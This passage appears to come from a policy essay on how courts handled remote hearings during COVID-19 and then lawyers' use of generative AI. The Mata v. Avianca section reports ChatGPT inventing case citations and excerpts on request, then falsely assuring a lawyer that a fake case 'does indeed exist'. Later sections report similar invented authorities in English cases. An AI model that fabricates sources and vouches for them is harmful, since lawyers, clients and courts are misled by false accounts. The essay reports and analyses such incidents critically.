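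Judges and lawyers soon ran into the limits of this power. In July 2020 Mr Justice Warby heard a libel claim with most people in court, a few witnesses on video, and a second courtroom for the press and public. The Coronavirus Act did not apply because the trial was not fully remote. Warby ordered that no live sound or pictures go anywhere else without the court's permission, but people in the United States, Cyprus and Russia followed the trial through a Zoom link for three days. In *Gubarev & Anor v Orbis Business Intelligence Ltd & Anor* (2020), the High Court called this "deeply worrying" and criticised the claimants' solicitors. Warby could still let a representative of the defendants' insurers who had caught Covid-19 read a live transcript at home in London, because live text had been a matter for judges since Lord Judge's guidance on Twitter.

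Parliament had also not made clear whether people outside England and Wales could lawfully observe a fully remote hearing, so in *Huber v. X Yachts* (2020) a judge planning one had to ask the parties.

The senior judges' messages influenced other judges even where the messages were not binding. Fountain Court Chambers' *Innovation in a time of uncertainty* (2020) describes a judge who considered both the guidance and the new Act before refusing to postpone a five-week trial with four factual witnesses and 13 experts. It also describes a seven-day trial that the court held on Zoom and streamed on YouTube.

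### The American route through Congress

American federal judges needed legislation to hold many criminal proceedings remotely. The federal criminal rules let courts hold only some proceedings by video, and only with the defendant's written consent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Judiciary and the Coronavirus Aid, Relief, and Economic Security Act*. The CARES Act, which became law on 27 March 2020, let the chief judge of a federal district authorise video or phone for further stages of a case, including guilty pleas and sentencing, once the Judicial Conference had found that the emergency would materially affect the courts. The Conference made that finding two days later.

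The judiciary nearly failed to get its wording on remote hearings into the bill. U.S. Courts recounts that a Senate staff member told judiciary officials on 24 March that the wording would probably be left out. Public defenders had insisted that defendants give informed consent to each remote proceeding. Each district also had to renew its emergency declaration every 90 days.

The Conference could relax its own policy on cameras without Congress, and on 29 March its executive committee allowed judges to let the press and public listen live by phone. The Conference could not relax Rule 53, so streaming criminal proceedings online stayed illegal. According to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Vermont, the authority for remote criminal hearings expired on 10 May 2023, and judges returned to the old criminal rules. Audio access to civil and bankruptcy cases could continue for the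 time being, because it depended only on the Conference's policy.

### Evidence from users

The Civil Justice Council, an advisory body chaired by the Master of the Rolls, ran the first substantial study in England and Wales. Natalie Byrom, research director at the charity the Legal Education Foundation, led it. The review opened on 1 May 2020 and closed two weeks later, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Civil Justice Council report on the impact of COVID-19*. Byrom told peers that its methods included an online survey, a consultation meeting, written submissions, a review of published research and an analysis of one week's court lists, according to the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *The constitutional implications of Covid-19* (2020).

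HMCTS published Clark's much larger evaluation in December 2021. The evaluation surveyed members of the public whose hearings took place between May and October 2020, including people who had attended in person. It also surveyed judges, lawyers and court staff in mid-2021, and included 180 interviews.

| | Rapid review, 2020 | HMCTS evaluation, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Survey responses | 1,077 | 8,328 |
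| Members of the public among them | 17 | 4,808 |
| Technical problems | In 44.7% of hearings | For about 20% of the public who attended remotely |
| Satisfaction | 71.5% positive or very positive | 63% of remote users satisfied, 56% of in-person users |
| Comparison with in-person hearings | Respondents' opinions only | A separate sample of in-person users |

Lawyers gave 871 of the 1,077 responses to the rapid review, according to 1 Crown Office Row's *Civil justice during Covid 19* (2020). Most respondents were content with their hearing but thought it worse than an in-person one, and satisfaction was lower for more recent hearings. Byrom suggested that people were becoming less generous. Hybrid hearings, with some people in the courtroom and others on a screen, had more technical trouble and more distressed participants than fully remote ones. The review's figures on problems and satisfaction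 come from Heath's *Impact of COVID-19 measures on civil courts report published*.

The sample probably made remote hearings look better than they were for the people most at risk. It over-represented the higher courts, and the freeze on repossessions had removed most housing cases, where litigants often have no lawyer. Nearly half the hearings still had technical problems, and Byrom reported that the judge's equipment was often the cause. One litigant in person drove to court, learned on arrival that the hearing was remote, and dialled in from his car on a mobile phone.

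Byrom was more critical of the courts' records. HMCTS had not collected data on what was happening in civil cases, so the team spent five hours a day with an experienced judge going through the published lists by hand. Byrom had given HMCTS recommendations on data collection in October 2019, but HMCTS had still not published its promised response.

Clark's evaluation included an in-person group, which the rapid review lacked, but the remote and in-person groups came from different kinds of case. In the Crown Court, which hears serious crime, 87% of users attended in person, as did 91% in the magistrates' courts. In social security appeals, 96% attended remotely. A person on trial may well be less satisfied with the experience than someone appealing a benefits decision, whether they attend remotely or in person. HMCTS weighted the answers to match the whole population of court users, but this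 does not make the two groups comparable. The seven-point advantage for remote hearings may therefore be due more to the types of case than to the video link.

Some of the worse results for remote hearings are easier to explain by the technology itself. Among people with a lawyer, 46% of those attending remotely found it easy to communicate with the lawyer during the hearing, compared with 57% of those attending in person. Most remote users were at home, and few sat with their lawyer. Among remote users who had technical problems, 65% understood what was happening, compared with 85% of those who had none. Of the judges who had held remote hearings with interpreters, 70% reported difficulties. Overall, 13% of judges preferred remote hearings, compared with 35% of lawyers.

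Neither study measured whether the format changed case outcomes. A tenant or benefits claimant might be more likely to lose by phone, but satisfaction surveys could not detect this, since people who lose unfairly may not know why. Byrom told the peers that without a counterfactual nobody could say whether remote hearings had made access to justice worse. Clark notes that HMCTS would normally have phased in such changes and evaluated them robustly, but that the switch happened too quickly for this.

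The University of Glasgow's *Civil Justice System's Pandemic Response*, an evaluation for the Scottish authorities, found that the use of remote hearings varied considerably between courts and tribunals. Researchers with access to case records could therefore still have made a rougher comparison later, between the outcomes of similar cases in courts that used video heavily and courts that did not. Once court buildings had reopened, judges could also have chosen the format of some routine hearings at random.

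### What became permanent

5RB's *Practice Direction on Video or Audio Hearings in Civil Proceedings* describes Practice Direction 51Y as a pilot that its makers intended to formalise through a rule change. They let nearly all of it lapse in March 2022, as the two-year limit on the Coronavirus Act approached. The version on the Ministry of Justice website keeps one sentence in force until 25 March 2023, under which a hearing that a journalist can join remotely is a public hearing.

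Parliament made the rest of the scheme for observers permanent. On 28 June 2022 a wider version of section 85A replaced the temporary one. It covers every tribunal, and it applies to in-person and hybrid hearings as well as fully remote ones, so a judge in Warby's position could now let observers watch online. Ministers set the tests in *The Remote Observation and Recording (Courts and Tribunals) Regulations 2022* (2022), with the agreement of the Lord Chief Justice. The judge must be satisfied that allowing access is in the interests of justice, that the equipment can support it, and that providing it will not create unreasonable work. The judge must also consider factors such as people's privacy, the effect on witnesses' evidence and whether any observers are abroad. Observers normally have to give their full name and email address. Someone who records a hearing without permission can now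 go to prison for up to two years, whereas the 2020 offence carried only a fine.

*Open Justice* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2022), the judges' guidance on the statute, describes the new list of considerations as a useful checklist of what a court would probably have considered anyway. This suggests that Parliament was largely writing down good practice. Under the guidance, a judge may start from the position that remote access is desirable for anyone entitled to sit in the courtroom, provided it is feasible and compatible with justice. The judge will usually need to give only "the briefest reasons". Brief reasons save time in a busy court, but they will make it hard to check whether judges are applying the test consistently.

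Judges still mostly decided whether to hold a hearing remotely. Burnett's February 2022 guidance on remote appearances in the Crown Court normally required barristers and solicitors to attend in person if they were questioning a witness, according to the Youth Justice Legal Centre's *New national guidance regarding remote attendance by advocates in the Crown Court*. The Bar Council's *Bar calls for greater consistency in use of remote hearings* reports that barristers broadly favour remote hearings but want judges to be more consistent about them.

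International guidance came later. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, has a commission on the efficiency of justice, which adopted guidelines on videoconferencing in June 2021 and a guide to remote hearings in June 2025. Schmidt (2026), in *Does soft law matter?*, explains that such guidelines advise countries on how to meet existing standards without creating new ones. National representatives, mostly from justice ministries, adopt them unanimously. Lithuania's Judicial Council referred to the 2021 guidelines in its own recommendations in August 2021. Schmidt, who is secretary of the commission's working group on technology, takes citations like this as evidence of influence. They show that national bodies read the guidelines, but not whether hearings improved. Most courts had been improvising for over a year by June 2021, so the guidelines could help refine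 national practice but came too late to shape the initial response.

### Speed and expiry dates

English judges moved to remote hearings within days, partly because the civil rules already allowed them and almost everyone had a phone. The emergency also removed the usual opposition. Burnett warned that without technology "access to justice will become a mirage". Lawyers, litigants and ministers all wanted the courts to keep working, so the Lord Chancellor had no reason to delay Practice Direction 51Y.

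Expiry dates made it easier to accept measures that nobody had time to consult on, because a judge or minister with doubts about private hearings could agree to them just for the length of the pandemic. Patton points out that most of the thinking about the consequences of Practice Direction 51Y took place after it came into force, whereas the disclosure pilot followed a two-year review.

Drafters set end dates for the emergency rules in different ways. The freeze on repossessions ran for a fixed 90 days. Practice Direction 51Y and the tribunals' equivalent, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Pilot Practice Direction* (2020), were to end with the Coronavirus Act. The American power was to end 30 days after the national emergency, or sooner if the Judicial Conference found that the courts were no longer materially affected. A fixed date is the easiest for court users to plan around. Drafters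 who tie a rule to an emergency do not have to guess how long the emergency will last, but the rule then ends when politicians declare the danger over, even if the procedure has proved useful.

That is roughly what happened to remote sentencing in the United States, where the old rules returned the day after the power expired. In England the deadlines led to more selective decisions. Judges kept the one sentence of their direction that they still needed, and Parliament replaced its temporary power with a better one. But an end date does not guarantee a careful decision. The disclosure pilot also had an end date, and the courts made it permanent despite poor reviews.

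An end date on a temporary rule forces a decision by then, but it does not supply the evidence for that decision. In March 2020, nobody arranged for courts to record the format and result of each hearing, which would have taken a clerk a few seconds per case. When the decisions came due two years later, judges and ministers had many opinions about remote hearings but almost no data on who had won and lost in them.

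## First orders on generative AI, 2023 to 2024

Courts had no control over when generative AI arrived, whereas they had decided when to move hearings online. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and any lawyer could use it to prepare a court document without telling anyone. Judges learned about the main risk when lawyers cited cases that did not exist.

*Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?*, by the retired federal judge Paul Grimm, the computer scientist Daniel Brown and Maura Grossman, whose research had helped persuade judges to accept technology-assisted review, explains how generative AI comes to invent cases. A language model produces text piece by piece, each time picking something likely to come next based on patterns in its training data. It usually gets a famous case right because thousands of sentences in the data pair the case's name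 with its subject. The data may contain almost nothing on an obscure point of law, but it still contains a great many citations in much the same form: two names, a volume and page number, a court and a year. The model fills in that form with likely names and numbers, and nothing in the process checks whether the case exists. When a user asked for a Tennessee case about a noisy dog, ChatGPT cited a Texas medical malpractice case and then wrote a newspaper story about the barking.

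### *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the claim, arguing that he had sued after the two-year limit set by the treaty on international flights. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses that limit.

Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had about 30 years' experience, all in state courts, and his firm's research service gave limited access to federal cases. He had heard of ChatGPT from press reports and his family and assumed it was "like a super search engine". He first asked it to argue the point, which it did without citing cases. When he asked for cases, and then for more, "the chatbot complied by making them up", in the judge's words.

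Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the document and filed it on 1 March. LoDuca checked the style but read none of the cases. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of them. Judge Kevin Castel could not find them either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies. The lawyers filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. One of them, *Varghese*, began as a claim over one man's death and turned into a claim about another man's missed flight. Schwartz had already failed to find *Varghese* in a database. When he asked ChatGPT whether it was real, it replied that the case "does indeed exist". On 25 May, after Castel had ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not be punished, Schwartz admitted what had happened.

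In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, Judge Castel (2023) fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 on 22 June and ordered them to write to their client, Mata, and to every judge whose name ChatGPT had put on an invented opinion. He relied on Rule 11 of the federal civil rules, under which anyone who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in law. Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's brief or his April orders.

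Judge Castel had raised the question of sanctions himself, and in the Second Circuit a judge who does that can sanction a lawyer under Rule 11 only for bad faith. He found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, mainly because of what they did after Avianca's warning.

### The first standing orders

The *New York Times* reported the story on 27 May 2023. Three days later Brantley Starr, a federal trial judge in Dallas, posted the first standing order on generative AI. Every lawyer had to file a certificate stating that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing, or that a person had checked any language it drafted against printed law reports or a traditional database. Starr would strike out filings from lawyers who did not comply. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Requires All Lawyers to File Certificates* reproduces the order with its reasons. Starr thought AI was useful for form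 divorces or for guessing what a judge might ask, but not for legal briefs, because it invents quotations and citations and, unlike a lawyer, has not sworn an oath. A later version also covered people representing themselves.

The court's template, the *Certificate Regarding Judge-Specific Requirements*, puts both alternatives in one sentence, so a lawyer signs the same words whether or not they used AI. Starr learns that someone has agreed to do the checking, but not whether a chatbot wrote anything. Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk, in the same district, uses a certificate with almost identical wording. *Judge Starr's AI Order Draws Praise* (Casady, 2023) reports that Texas lawyers welcomed the order as a reminder of their professional obligations.

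Other judges required more. On 6 June Michael Baylson, in Pennsylvania, required anyone who had used AI "in any way" in a filing to disclose it and to certify that they had verified every citation. The order was not limited to generative AI, and Ropes & Gray's *Judges Guide Attorneys on AI Pitfalls with Standing Orders* (2023) points out that it could therefore apply to technology-assisted review, which judges had been approving for a decade.

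Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes, in Chicago, drafted an order the day after Starr's. *Standing Order for Civil Cases Before Magistrate Judge Fuentes* (Fuentes, 2023) required parties to name the AI tool they had used. In a version dated 8 June, Fuentes also asked how they had used it. On the same day, Stephen Vaden of the Court of International Trade told parties to identify the passages that AI had drafted and to certify that using it had not exposed anyone's confidential business information.

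These four judges wrote before Castel's ruling, so they could not know that an existing rule would be enough to punish Mata's lawyers. The first Canadian directions came just after the ruling. On 23 June the Court of King's Bench of Manitoba announced that where AI had been used to prepare a filing, "the materials must indicate how artificial intelligence was used". The Supreme Court of Yukon issued a similar direction three days later.

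By the end of 2023, at least 14 federal trial courts had some kind of AI rule, according to eDiscovery Today's *5th Circuit Considering Certification Rule for Generative AI* (2023). The rules differed a good deal. In November, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, a federal judge in California, told lawyers to check AI output personally and to keep their prompts. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2024) describes an order by Michael Newman, a federal judge in Ohio, that bans AI except for "information gathered from legal search engines". It is unclear whether this exception covers chatbots built into those search engines.

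### Guidance for whole court systems

Elsewhere, senior judges generally waited longer and wrote for many courts at once. On 7 December 2023, New Zealand's courts published separate guidelines for judges, lawyers and non-lawyers, covering courts and tribunals generally. Lawyers and litigants have to declare AI use only if the court or tribunal asks, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff*.

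The Federal Court of Canada issued its notice on AI on 20 December 2023 and revised it in May 2024. The notice requires a declaration when AI directly provided content in a document prepared for litigation. It makes an exception for AI that only comments on, or proposes edits to, "content already created by a human" (quoted in Ciumei and Chan, 2025, *A survey of guidance on the use of generative artificial intelligence*). A lawyer must therefore declare the use of a chatbot to write a paragraph of the document, but not to criticise a draft.

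The Supreme Court of Victoria, in Australia, published guidelines for litigants in May 2024. They stress understanding how the tools work and apply lawyers' existing duties, such as candour to the court, to AI use. A declaration may also be necessary. Singapore followed on 1 October 2024 with a guide, issued as a registrar's circular, for its Supreme Court, State Courts and Family Justice Courts. Users must check AI output. A court can ask whether they used AI, require them to declare that they have followed the guide, and order a party who ignored it to pay costs.

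A single text for a whole court system also spares lawyers the judge-by-judge search that American standing orders require.

### Two Texas decisions in one week

The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which hears appeals from Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, was the first federal appeals court to consider an AI rule. In November 2023, its *Notice of Proposed Amendment to 5th Cir. R. 32.3* proposed adding a certification to the form on which lawyers already confirm the length and typeface of their briefs. Filers would tick one of two boxes, stating either that no generative AI program had helped draft the document, or that one had and a human had reviewed all the generated text for accuracy. The court could strike the document and punish the signer for a material misrepresentation.

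The wording of the Fifth Circuit's rule resembled Starr's, but its separate boxes meant a lawyer who had used AI would have to reveal it. More than a dozen lawyers and a Texas federal judge objected, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit AI Rule Criticized as Unnecessary, Ambiguous* (2024). Paykin (2026), in *Is This AI Rule Necessary?*, reports that one commenter thought AI-focused court rules risked being "a passing fad".

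The Fifth Circuit dropped its proposed rule on AI-drafted documents in June 2024 (Martinson, 2024, *5th Circ. Won't Adopt Rule On AI-Drafted Docs*). In the one-paragraph *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, the court said that it had considered the comments and would not adopt a special rule "at this time", and reminded lawyers that the rules already require them to check their filings. It didn't say which objections persuaded the judges.

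In the same week, by contrast, the federal trial judges of the Northern District of Texas, whose rulings the Fifth Circuit reviews, adopted a local rule after a public comment period. The rule is set out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Special Order No. 2-98* (2024). From 3 September 2024, anyone who files a brief prepared using generative AI must say so on its first page, and the judge can ask which parts. A party that says nothing certifies that AI prepared no part of the brief. The rule does not mention checking AI output, which had been the whole purpose of Starr's order in the same district.

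In December 2024 a judge held that the rule covered briefs but not complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, according to Law360's *Texas AI Disclosure Rule Applies To Briefs, Not Complaints, Judge Says* (2024). A litigant without a lawyer could therefore have used a chatbot to draft a whole complaint without disclosing it.

In *Wilson v. KIPP Texas, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas applied the rule. A lawyer had ChatGPT compare two job descriptions and put the results, including 11 quotations that did not exist, into a client's sworn statement. The brief relied on that statement and carried no AI declaration. Judge Ed Kinkeade treated this omission as a false certificate. The opposing party, a school operator, had already found the invented quotations by reading the job description. Kinkeade penalized the lawyer for breaching Rule 11, ordering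 him to pay part of his opponent's costs and take two hours of training. The local rule gave the court a second breach to record, but it did not prevent or reveal the invented quotations.

### Four designs

The texts of 2023 and 2024 mostly follow one of four designs, though some combine them.

| Design | What the filer must do | Examples | Key phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility only | Nothing new; existing duties apply | Fifth Circuit | "'I used AI' will not be an excuse" |
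| Verification duty | Check AI output, and sometimes certify it | Starr, Martínez-Olguín | "personally confirm for themselves the accuracy" |
| AI declaration in every case | Say so whenever AI was used | Baylson, Fuentes, Vaden, Manitoba, Yukon, Northern District of Texas; Federal Court of Canada with an exception | "must indicate how artificial intelligence was used" |
| Declaration when asked | Check the output, and answer if the court asks | New Zealand, Singapore | "not required unless asked by the court or tribunal" |

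The last phrase is the Victorian Law Reform Commission's summary of the New Zealand guidelines. Victoria's own guidelines fall between the last two rows, because they say a declaration may be necessary but don't specify when.

American courts have mostly chosen lighter rules. An undated count in Ropes & Gray's tracker lists 479 orders and notices that suggest caution, 190 that require a declaration, verification or both, and five that ban AI. Paykin writes that judges have since withdrawn, narrowed or quietly dropped most of the early federal orders, including Fuentes's. Almost a year after issuing his order, Fuentes decided that it was no longer necessary and was slightly burdensome, according to Law360's *Ill. Magistrate Judge Fuentes Talks Pulling Back AI Order*.

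### The argument over a general AI declaration

Judges cannot reliably identify AI text by reading it, and detection software is little better. One detector wrongly flagged essays by non-native English speakers, and OpenAI withdrew its own because it was inaccurate. Courts therefore have to rely on filers to tell them when AI was used. Supporters of mandatory disclosure want filers to do so in a sentence on the first page. They expect that filers will then check their work before signing it, and that judges and opposing parties will examine it more closely.

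There is little reason to think that declaring AI use helps courts find mistakes. Avianca's lawyers found the problem without a declaration by looking up the cited cases, which takes the same effort whoever wrote the brief. Filers who declare AI use are also likely to be the more careful ones. As AI spreads into ordinary word processors and legal databases, most filings would carry the declaration, and judges could no longer use it to decide which filings to check.

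A declaration is more useful when the harm is hard to detect. If a lawyer pastes a competitor's trade secrets into a chatbot, the competitor may never find out. Vaden's order addresses this by letting any party ask the court for a remedy after reading the declaration. Courts that handle a lot of confidential material therefore have a better reason to require declarations than courts worried only about fabricated citations.

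The claim that a declaration makes lawyers check their filings has more support. Schwartz told Castel, "I just never thought it could be made up", and he would have known better if he had read an order like Starr's. But such an order would probably not have stopped LoDuca, who signed the March filing under penalty of perjury without reading any of the cases in it. A warning with no required declaration could also have informed Schwartz. Grossman, Grimm and Brown do not object to such warnings and would even let courts ask self-represented litigants whether they used AI, though they oppose separate orders for lawyers.

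#### Whether existing duties are enough

Their main reason is that existing rules already cover the misconduct. Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry before anyone signs a filing, and a similar rule covers discovery documents. Professional rules require lawyers to be competent, keep clients' secrets and not mislead the court. They argue that a lawyer who is not deterred by the threat of losing a licence is unlikely to be deterred by one judge's standing order.

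*Mata* supports this only in part. Castel could punish the lawyers because he found bad faith, and he said that sloppy research alone would not have met that standard. A lawyer who was honestly fooled and withdrew the brief at once might have escaped a penalty. An opponent can ask for sanctions without proving bad faith, but the lawyer then has 21 days to withdraw the filing. Castel also noted that a prior warning counts as evidence of bad faith, so an order that spells out the risk makes Rule 11 easier to enforce. This is a good argument for warnings and verification duties, whether or not lawyers declare that they used AI.

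Rule 11 already applied to filings with unchecked AI content, but people still submitted them. The Eastern District of Texas tightened its own AI rule from December 2025 after seeing more of these filings, according to Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*.

#### Whether anyone can define "use"

Carolyn Elefant, a lawyer who commented on the Fifth Circuit's proposal, asked when a lawyer "uses" generative AI. Paykin quotes her examples of a lawyer who considers the AI's wording but rejects it, and one who accepts it but rewrites all but a few words. The Institute for Justice, a public-interest law firm, gives two more examples in its *Comment in Response to Notice of Proposed Amendment* (2024). Its lawyers use an editing program that might, in a future version, use AI to replace "notwithstanding the fact that" with "even though".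 A lawyer could also copy a paragraph from a colleague's research memo without knowing that a legal database's AI had written it.

The Canadian exception covers the editing program, because the program only suggests changes to a human's text. It does not cover the memo, where the AI wrote the words and the person who signs the brief does not know that. The firm would have to track AI text through its internal documents, which is a lot of work if someone has already checked the paragraph. The Texas wording can also be read broadly. The rule covers a brief "prepared using" AI, and Kinkeade applied it to AI text in a supporting document that the brief cited.

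#### Whether it deters useful tools

The Institute for Justice told the Fifth Circuit that, under the proposed rule, a lawyer who had ChatGPT write a whole motion would tick the same box as one who wrote the motion and asked ChatGPT to make one section clearer without changing its meaning. The second lawyer, fearing that the judge would assume ChatGPT had written the whole motion, might stop using the tool, or might use it and lie, which would be almost impossible to detect. EDRM's *Are We Choking the Golden Goose?* raises a similar worry about "undue stigma". Grossman, Grimm and Brown add that discouraging the use of these tools would partly hurt people who cannot afford a lawyer.

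The objectors supported their predictions with examples rather than data. The predictions are plausible, because a lawyer gains nothing by declaring AI use and may lose some of the judge's trust. But nobody measured how many lawyers avoided AI because of an order, and Fuentes, who tried such an order for almost a year, called the burden slight.

The Institute for Justice proposed a narrower certificate, in which the filer would state that a human had checked any AI text, without saying whether AI had been used. Starr's certificate already worked in much the same way. Such a certificate reminds the signer to check and gives the court someone to hold responsible, as a general declaration of AI use does, and a careful lawyer has no reason to hide having used AI. The general declaration adds only the information that AI was used, which few judges could act on, since they would have to check the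 citations anyway. New Zealand and Singapore let judges ask for that information, but a judge will usually ask only after someone notices that a citation looks wrong. Where neither side has a lawyer, the judge may have to be the one who notices.

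## Rules on AI for lawyers, witnesses and litigants, 2025 to 2026

By 2025 English lawyers had plenty of advice about chatbots. The Bar Standards Board, the barristers' regulator, published a blog post about *Mata v. Avianca* in October 2023, and the solicitors' regulator published a similar warning the next month. Senior judges issued guidance for the judiciary that December, and the Bar Council, which represents barristers, added its own in January 2024. None of these texts was a rule of court, and some lawyers continued to cite cases that did not exist.

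### *Ayinde v Haringey*

Two such cases reached senior judges together in May 2025. The High Court's judgment, *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), came out on 6 June and rests on the court's inherent power to enforce the duties lawyers owe it.

Frederick Ayinde wanted the London Borough of Haringey to house him while it reviewed its decision that he had no priority need. A pupil (trainee) barrister wrote his claim for a charity's law centre. She cited five cases that do not exist, one of them under the reference number of a real case about business rates. She also wrote that the council had a duty to house him, although the statute says that it "may". When the council's solicitor said he could not find the cases, the law centre sent a reply she had drafted, which referred to "cosmetic errors" and declined to explain them. In April a judge ordered her and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

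The barrister denied using AI tools for her research. In the High Court's view, she had either included the fake cases deliberately or used AI and then untruthfully denied it, and either would be contempt of court. The judges chose not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and partly because they had questions about the people who had trained and supervised her. They referred her to her regulator and warned other lawyers not to treat the decision as a precedent.

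In the other case, a businessman was suing Qatar National Bank for £89.4 million. His side gave the court 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that do not exist. He had done the research himself, partly with public AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. One invented decision carried the name of Mrs Justice Dias, the judge reading the papers. The High Court accepted that the solicitor had not known the cases were fake, since a deliberate attempt to fool her that way was bound to fail, but still referred him and his firm to their regulator.

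The judgment also sets out what a court can do to a lawyer who files false material.

| Response | When the High Court thought it suitable |
|---|---|
| Public criticism | Almost never enough on its own |
| Order to pay another party's wasted costs | The lawyer acted improperly, unreasonably or negligently, and this cost the other party money |
| Referral to the lawyer's regulator | Likely whenever a lawyer puts false citations before a court |
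| Contempt proceedings, with up to two years in prison | The lawyer knew the material was false, or did not honestly believe it was true |
| Referral to the police for perverting the course of justice, with a maximum of life in prison | Deliberate deception, in the worst cases |

A judge can also strike out the whole case. In May 2025 another High Court judge struck out the case of a former solicitor who had cited 25 non-existent cases and never withdrawn them.

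The wasted costs order covers more conduct than the sanction in *Mata*, which depended on a finding of bad faith. An English judge can make a lawyer pay for mere carelessness if it cost somebody money. The case for a new verification duty is therefore weaker in England than in the United States, because the existing duty already covers a lawyer who was honestly fooled.

The judges wrote that there was "no shortage of professional guidance" and that issuing it "on its own is insufficient". They told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps to make sure their lawyers comply, and said the court would ask at future hearings of this kind whether they had. They also sent the judgment to the professional bodies and invited them to consider urgently what else to do.

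The facts of *Ayinde* support this. The barrister told the court that she knew AI was not a reliable source, so more guidance would hardly have helped, whereas a supervisor who looked up the cases would have caught the problem in minutes. The law centre had never checked its barristers' citations and has now told its staff to check them all. But these hearings cannot show how much the guidance achieved, because lawyers who read the Bar Council's warning and deleted a fake case are not referred to the High Court.

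### The New South Wales practice note

The Supreme Court of New South Wales went well beyond advice. Its Chief Justice, Andrew Bell, issued practice note SC Gen 23 in November 2024, after consulting the state's two main professional bodies. He replaced it on 28 January 2025, six days before it was due to take effect. The court's *Generative AI Practice Note and Judicial Guidelines* (2024) contains the original text, and its *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* (2025) contains the replacement.

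The practice note covers general chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Claude, and AI products made for lawyers. It excludes spelling and grammar tools, transcription, translation, search engines that only list websites, and legal databases that use AI to search. Some products could be covered or exempt depending on how they are used. The note lists Westlaw Precision and Lexis Advance AI as examples of generative AI, but a lawyer who uses one of them only to search for judgments seems to be exempt.

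What a lawyer or litigant may do depends on the document.

- **Witness statements, affidavits (sworn statements) and character references.** Nobody may use generative AI to write them, or to alter, embellish, strengthen, dilute or rephrase what the witness says. Each one must state that AI did not generate its content.
- **Attachments that a witness creates for the case.** AI is allowed only with the court's permission, in exceptional cases. The application must name the program and version and explain the benefit.
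- **Written arguments.** AI is allowed. The author must then confirm in the document that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant, and do the same for every reference to the evidence.
- **Expert reports.** An expert needs permission before using AI to draft any part. The report must then identify the AI-assisted parts and the program, and attach a record of how the expert used it, including prompts, unless the court waives this.

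The rule on expert reports applies before the work starts. The practice note's examples include analysing sound or video and running statistics on very large data sets. An engineer with a good reason to use such software must first tell the judge what it is for and which documents it will process. This takes time and money, but it lets the opponent object in advance, as parties could in disputes over technology-assisted review.

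The practice note does not require a general AI declaration for written arguments. However, an author has to include the confirmation about citations only "where Gen AI has been used", so anyone who includes it reveals that they used AI.

The January amendments mostly relaxed the text.

| Subject | November 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Material under a suppression order, or that someone had to hand over under compulsion | Never enter it into any AI program | Allowed if the platform keeps it confidential, the lawyer uses it only for that case, and no AI model trains on it |
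| Checking citations | Not with generative AI | Not with generative AI alone |
| Work before drafting a witness statement | No exception | Allowed if "merely preparatory" |
| Translation | No exception | Outside the practice note |
| Chronologies | Outside the practice note | Allowed, but the confidentiality conditions apply |

The first change mattered most because it loosened a broad restriction. Large cases rely on documents that one side was forced to hand over, and the November text would have kept lawyers from using generative AI on them even inside a secure system. The last change tightened the rules. Under the November text, a lawyer could apparently have pasted confidential documents into any chatbot to produce a chronology, because the definition of generative AI did not cover chronologies.

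Bell had consulted before November, but he rewrote the ban on confidential material within ten weeks. He held a briefing for lawyers on 2 December and invited questions beforehand, though the amendment history gives no reasons for the changes. He made them before the text bound anyone, and the practice note provides for further periodic reviews.

The practice note lists no penalties and relies on the court's ordinary powers and lawyers' professional duties. Companion guidelines tell judges how to spot undeclared AI use. One warning sign is foreign spelling. The High Court noticed the same sign in *Ayinde*, where the fake passages spelled "emphasized" with a z.

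The *Practice Note* of the Local Court of New South Wales, the state's lower court for smaller cases, adopted SC Gen 23 from 12 January 2026 "in its current form and as it may from time to time be amended". Lawyers therefore have one text for both courts, and any change the Chief Justice makes applies automatically in the Local Court, whose users are less likely to have lawyers.

### The Civil Justice Council's long route to a practice direction

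The Civil Justice Council, which had commissioned the rapid review of remote hearings, took much longer over AI. It agreed in January 2025 to set up a working group of judges, lawyers and a lay representative, according to its *Use of AI in preparing court documents*. Sir Colin Birss, then deputy head of civil justice, chaired the group, which had to decide whether lawyers needed rules on using AI to prepare court documents and later extended the question to experts.

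The Civil Justice Council published its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, for consultation on 17 February 2026. The group looked briefly at other countries and found no consensus. A May 2025 order by José Arteaga, a federal magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, is among the more demanding rules. Anyone who uses generative AI on a filing in his cases must say so, mark the generated portions, name the tool, explain how they used it and certify every citation.

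The group proposed nothing like this for legal arguments. It saw no need for an AI declaration as long as a document carries the name of the lawyer who takes responsibility for it. It worried that declarations would lead to more questions and delay, and that lawyers would soon struggle to say when they had used AI, because software makers are building it into ordinary legal tools. It also feared that naming the tool might seem to shift responsibility from the lawyer to the software. Garfield Law, a regulated law firm in England, already uses AI to produce simple court documents under solicitors' supervision, and every one of them would need a declaration if the rule applied to legal arguments.

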